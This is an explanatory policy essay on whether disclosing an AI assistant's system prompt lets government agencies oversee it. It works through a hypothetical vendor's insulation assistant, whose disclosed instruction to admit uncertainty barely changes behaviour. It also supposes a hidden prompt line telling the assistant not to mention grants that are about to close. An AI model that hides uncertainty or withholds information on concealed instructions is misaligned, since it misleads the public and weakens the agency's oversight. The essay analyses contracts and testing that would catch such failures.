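What Neumann and colleagues call a compliance illusion can arise without any dishonesty. Imagine a company called Larkfield that sells a federal agency an assistant for answering the public's questions about home insulation. The agency asks for the system prompt and receives this:

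```
Answer questions about insulation, heating and grants.
Treat every user alike, whatever their politics.
When the evidence is incomplete, tell the user so.
```

An official who compares this with the two principles will be satisfied, because the second line contains a promise of neutrality and the third closely follows the principle of truth-seeking.

Now suppose that the agency writes 2,000 questions on which the evidence is incomplete, such as how long a new kind of foam will last. It runs them with the full prompt and again without the third line:

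| Invented test | Replies that acknowledged the uncertainty | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the third line | 1,060 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Without the third line | 1,020 of 2,000 | 51% |

The same calculation as for the kettle shop's refund rule gives an interval from about −1 to 5 percentage points. The line therefore has little effect, if any, and 47% of replies still hide the uncertainty. Larkfield may have copied the principle into its prompt and assumed the model would follow it. The agency would then have a satisfactory prompt on file even though the assistant regularly misleads people.

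The contract determines whether anyone discovers the fault. Under the memorandum alone, the agency could read the prompt and stop there. The Energy Department's clause would make Larkfield document the assistant's known limitations and correct systemic inaccuracies after the department complained. But Larkfield might cite its prompt as one of the "reasonably designed processes" for accuracy that the clause requires. If an agency used the GSA's right to run its own tests and included questions of this kind, the tests would expose the fault quickly.

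If Larkfield had seen the same figures and still presented the third line as its safeguard, the line would suggest that Larkfield wanted to satisfy the official more than it wanted an honest assistant.

### What disclosure is still worth

Defenders of disclosure can fairly argue that it gives the agency a statement to hold Larkfield to, but the third line is an instruction to a model, not a promise to the agency. If the assistant hides uncertainty, Larkfield can say that it disclosed the instruction accurately and never guaranteed the result.

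But Larkfield has told the agency that its assistant runs on this text. Suppose a fourth line later turns up in the logs, "Don't mention grants that close this month." Larkfield's answer would then have been false or incomplete, and the agency could act on that without finding out why anyone wrote the line. The Energy Department's clause makes the transparency duties a condition of payment, so the department could demand a correction and withhold money if Larkfield didn't make one.

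A contract can also turn the instruction into a measurable promise. Larkfield could agree that its assistant will acknowledge uncertainty in at least 95% of replies to a set of questions that both sides have approved. The agency would then not need to argue about what the prompt implied.

Neumann and colleagues want governments to pair prompt text with evidence of behaviour, take the whole prompt stack into account and have changes documented with reasons. The existing documents do this only in part:

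| | Changes to prompts | Layers | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memorandum | Agencies should consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features | Agencies may ask about the developer's prompts and an intermediary's | Agencies may ask for the vendor's results |
| Energy Department clause | Contractors must announce several kinds of change, but the list doesn't name prompts | Contractors must explain, on request, how they modified another company's model | Contractors must test, but not expressly with the prompt they described |
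| EU Code, according to Neumann and colleagues | No versions, change logs or triggers for a new evaluation | No provision for several layers | Evaluators receive the prompt, but the Code doesn't say how to assess whether its effects are stable |

Behavioural tests would add the most protection for the public. A test of the finished assistant would have caught Larkfield's problem even if the agency had held an outdated prompt or none at all. Neumann and colleagues recommend setting clear thresholds and meeting them before release. This would also stop a vendor from deciding afterwards that 53% was good enough.

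A duty to disclose every layer of the prompt would help the agency get the fault corrected. If the model's provider has instructed the model to sound confident, Larkfield could rewrite the third line of its own prompt many times without fixing the fault.

A dated version history would be the most valuable addition for questions of intent. If Larkfield added its second and third lines the day after the agency asked to see the prompt, the history would show that, along with anything Larkfield removed the same day.

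Neumann and colleagues advise against imposing the same duties on every product and warn that one government's requirements can spread to other countries. A company that sells worldwide may find it simpler to use one prompt everywhere, so a sentence written for American agencies could shape replies in countries whose governments never asked for it. An investigator there might take the sentence as a sign of the company's own views, unless the company's records showed that it came from a federal contract.
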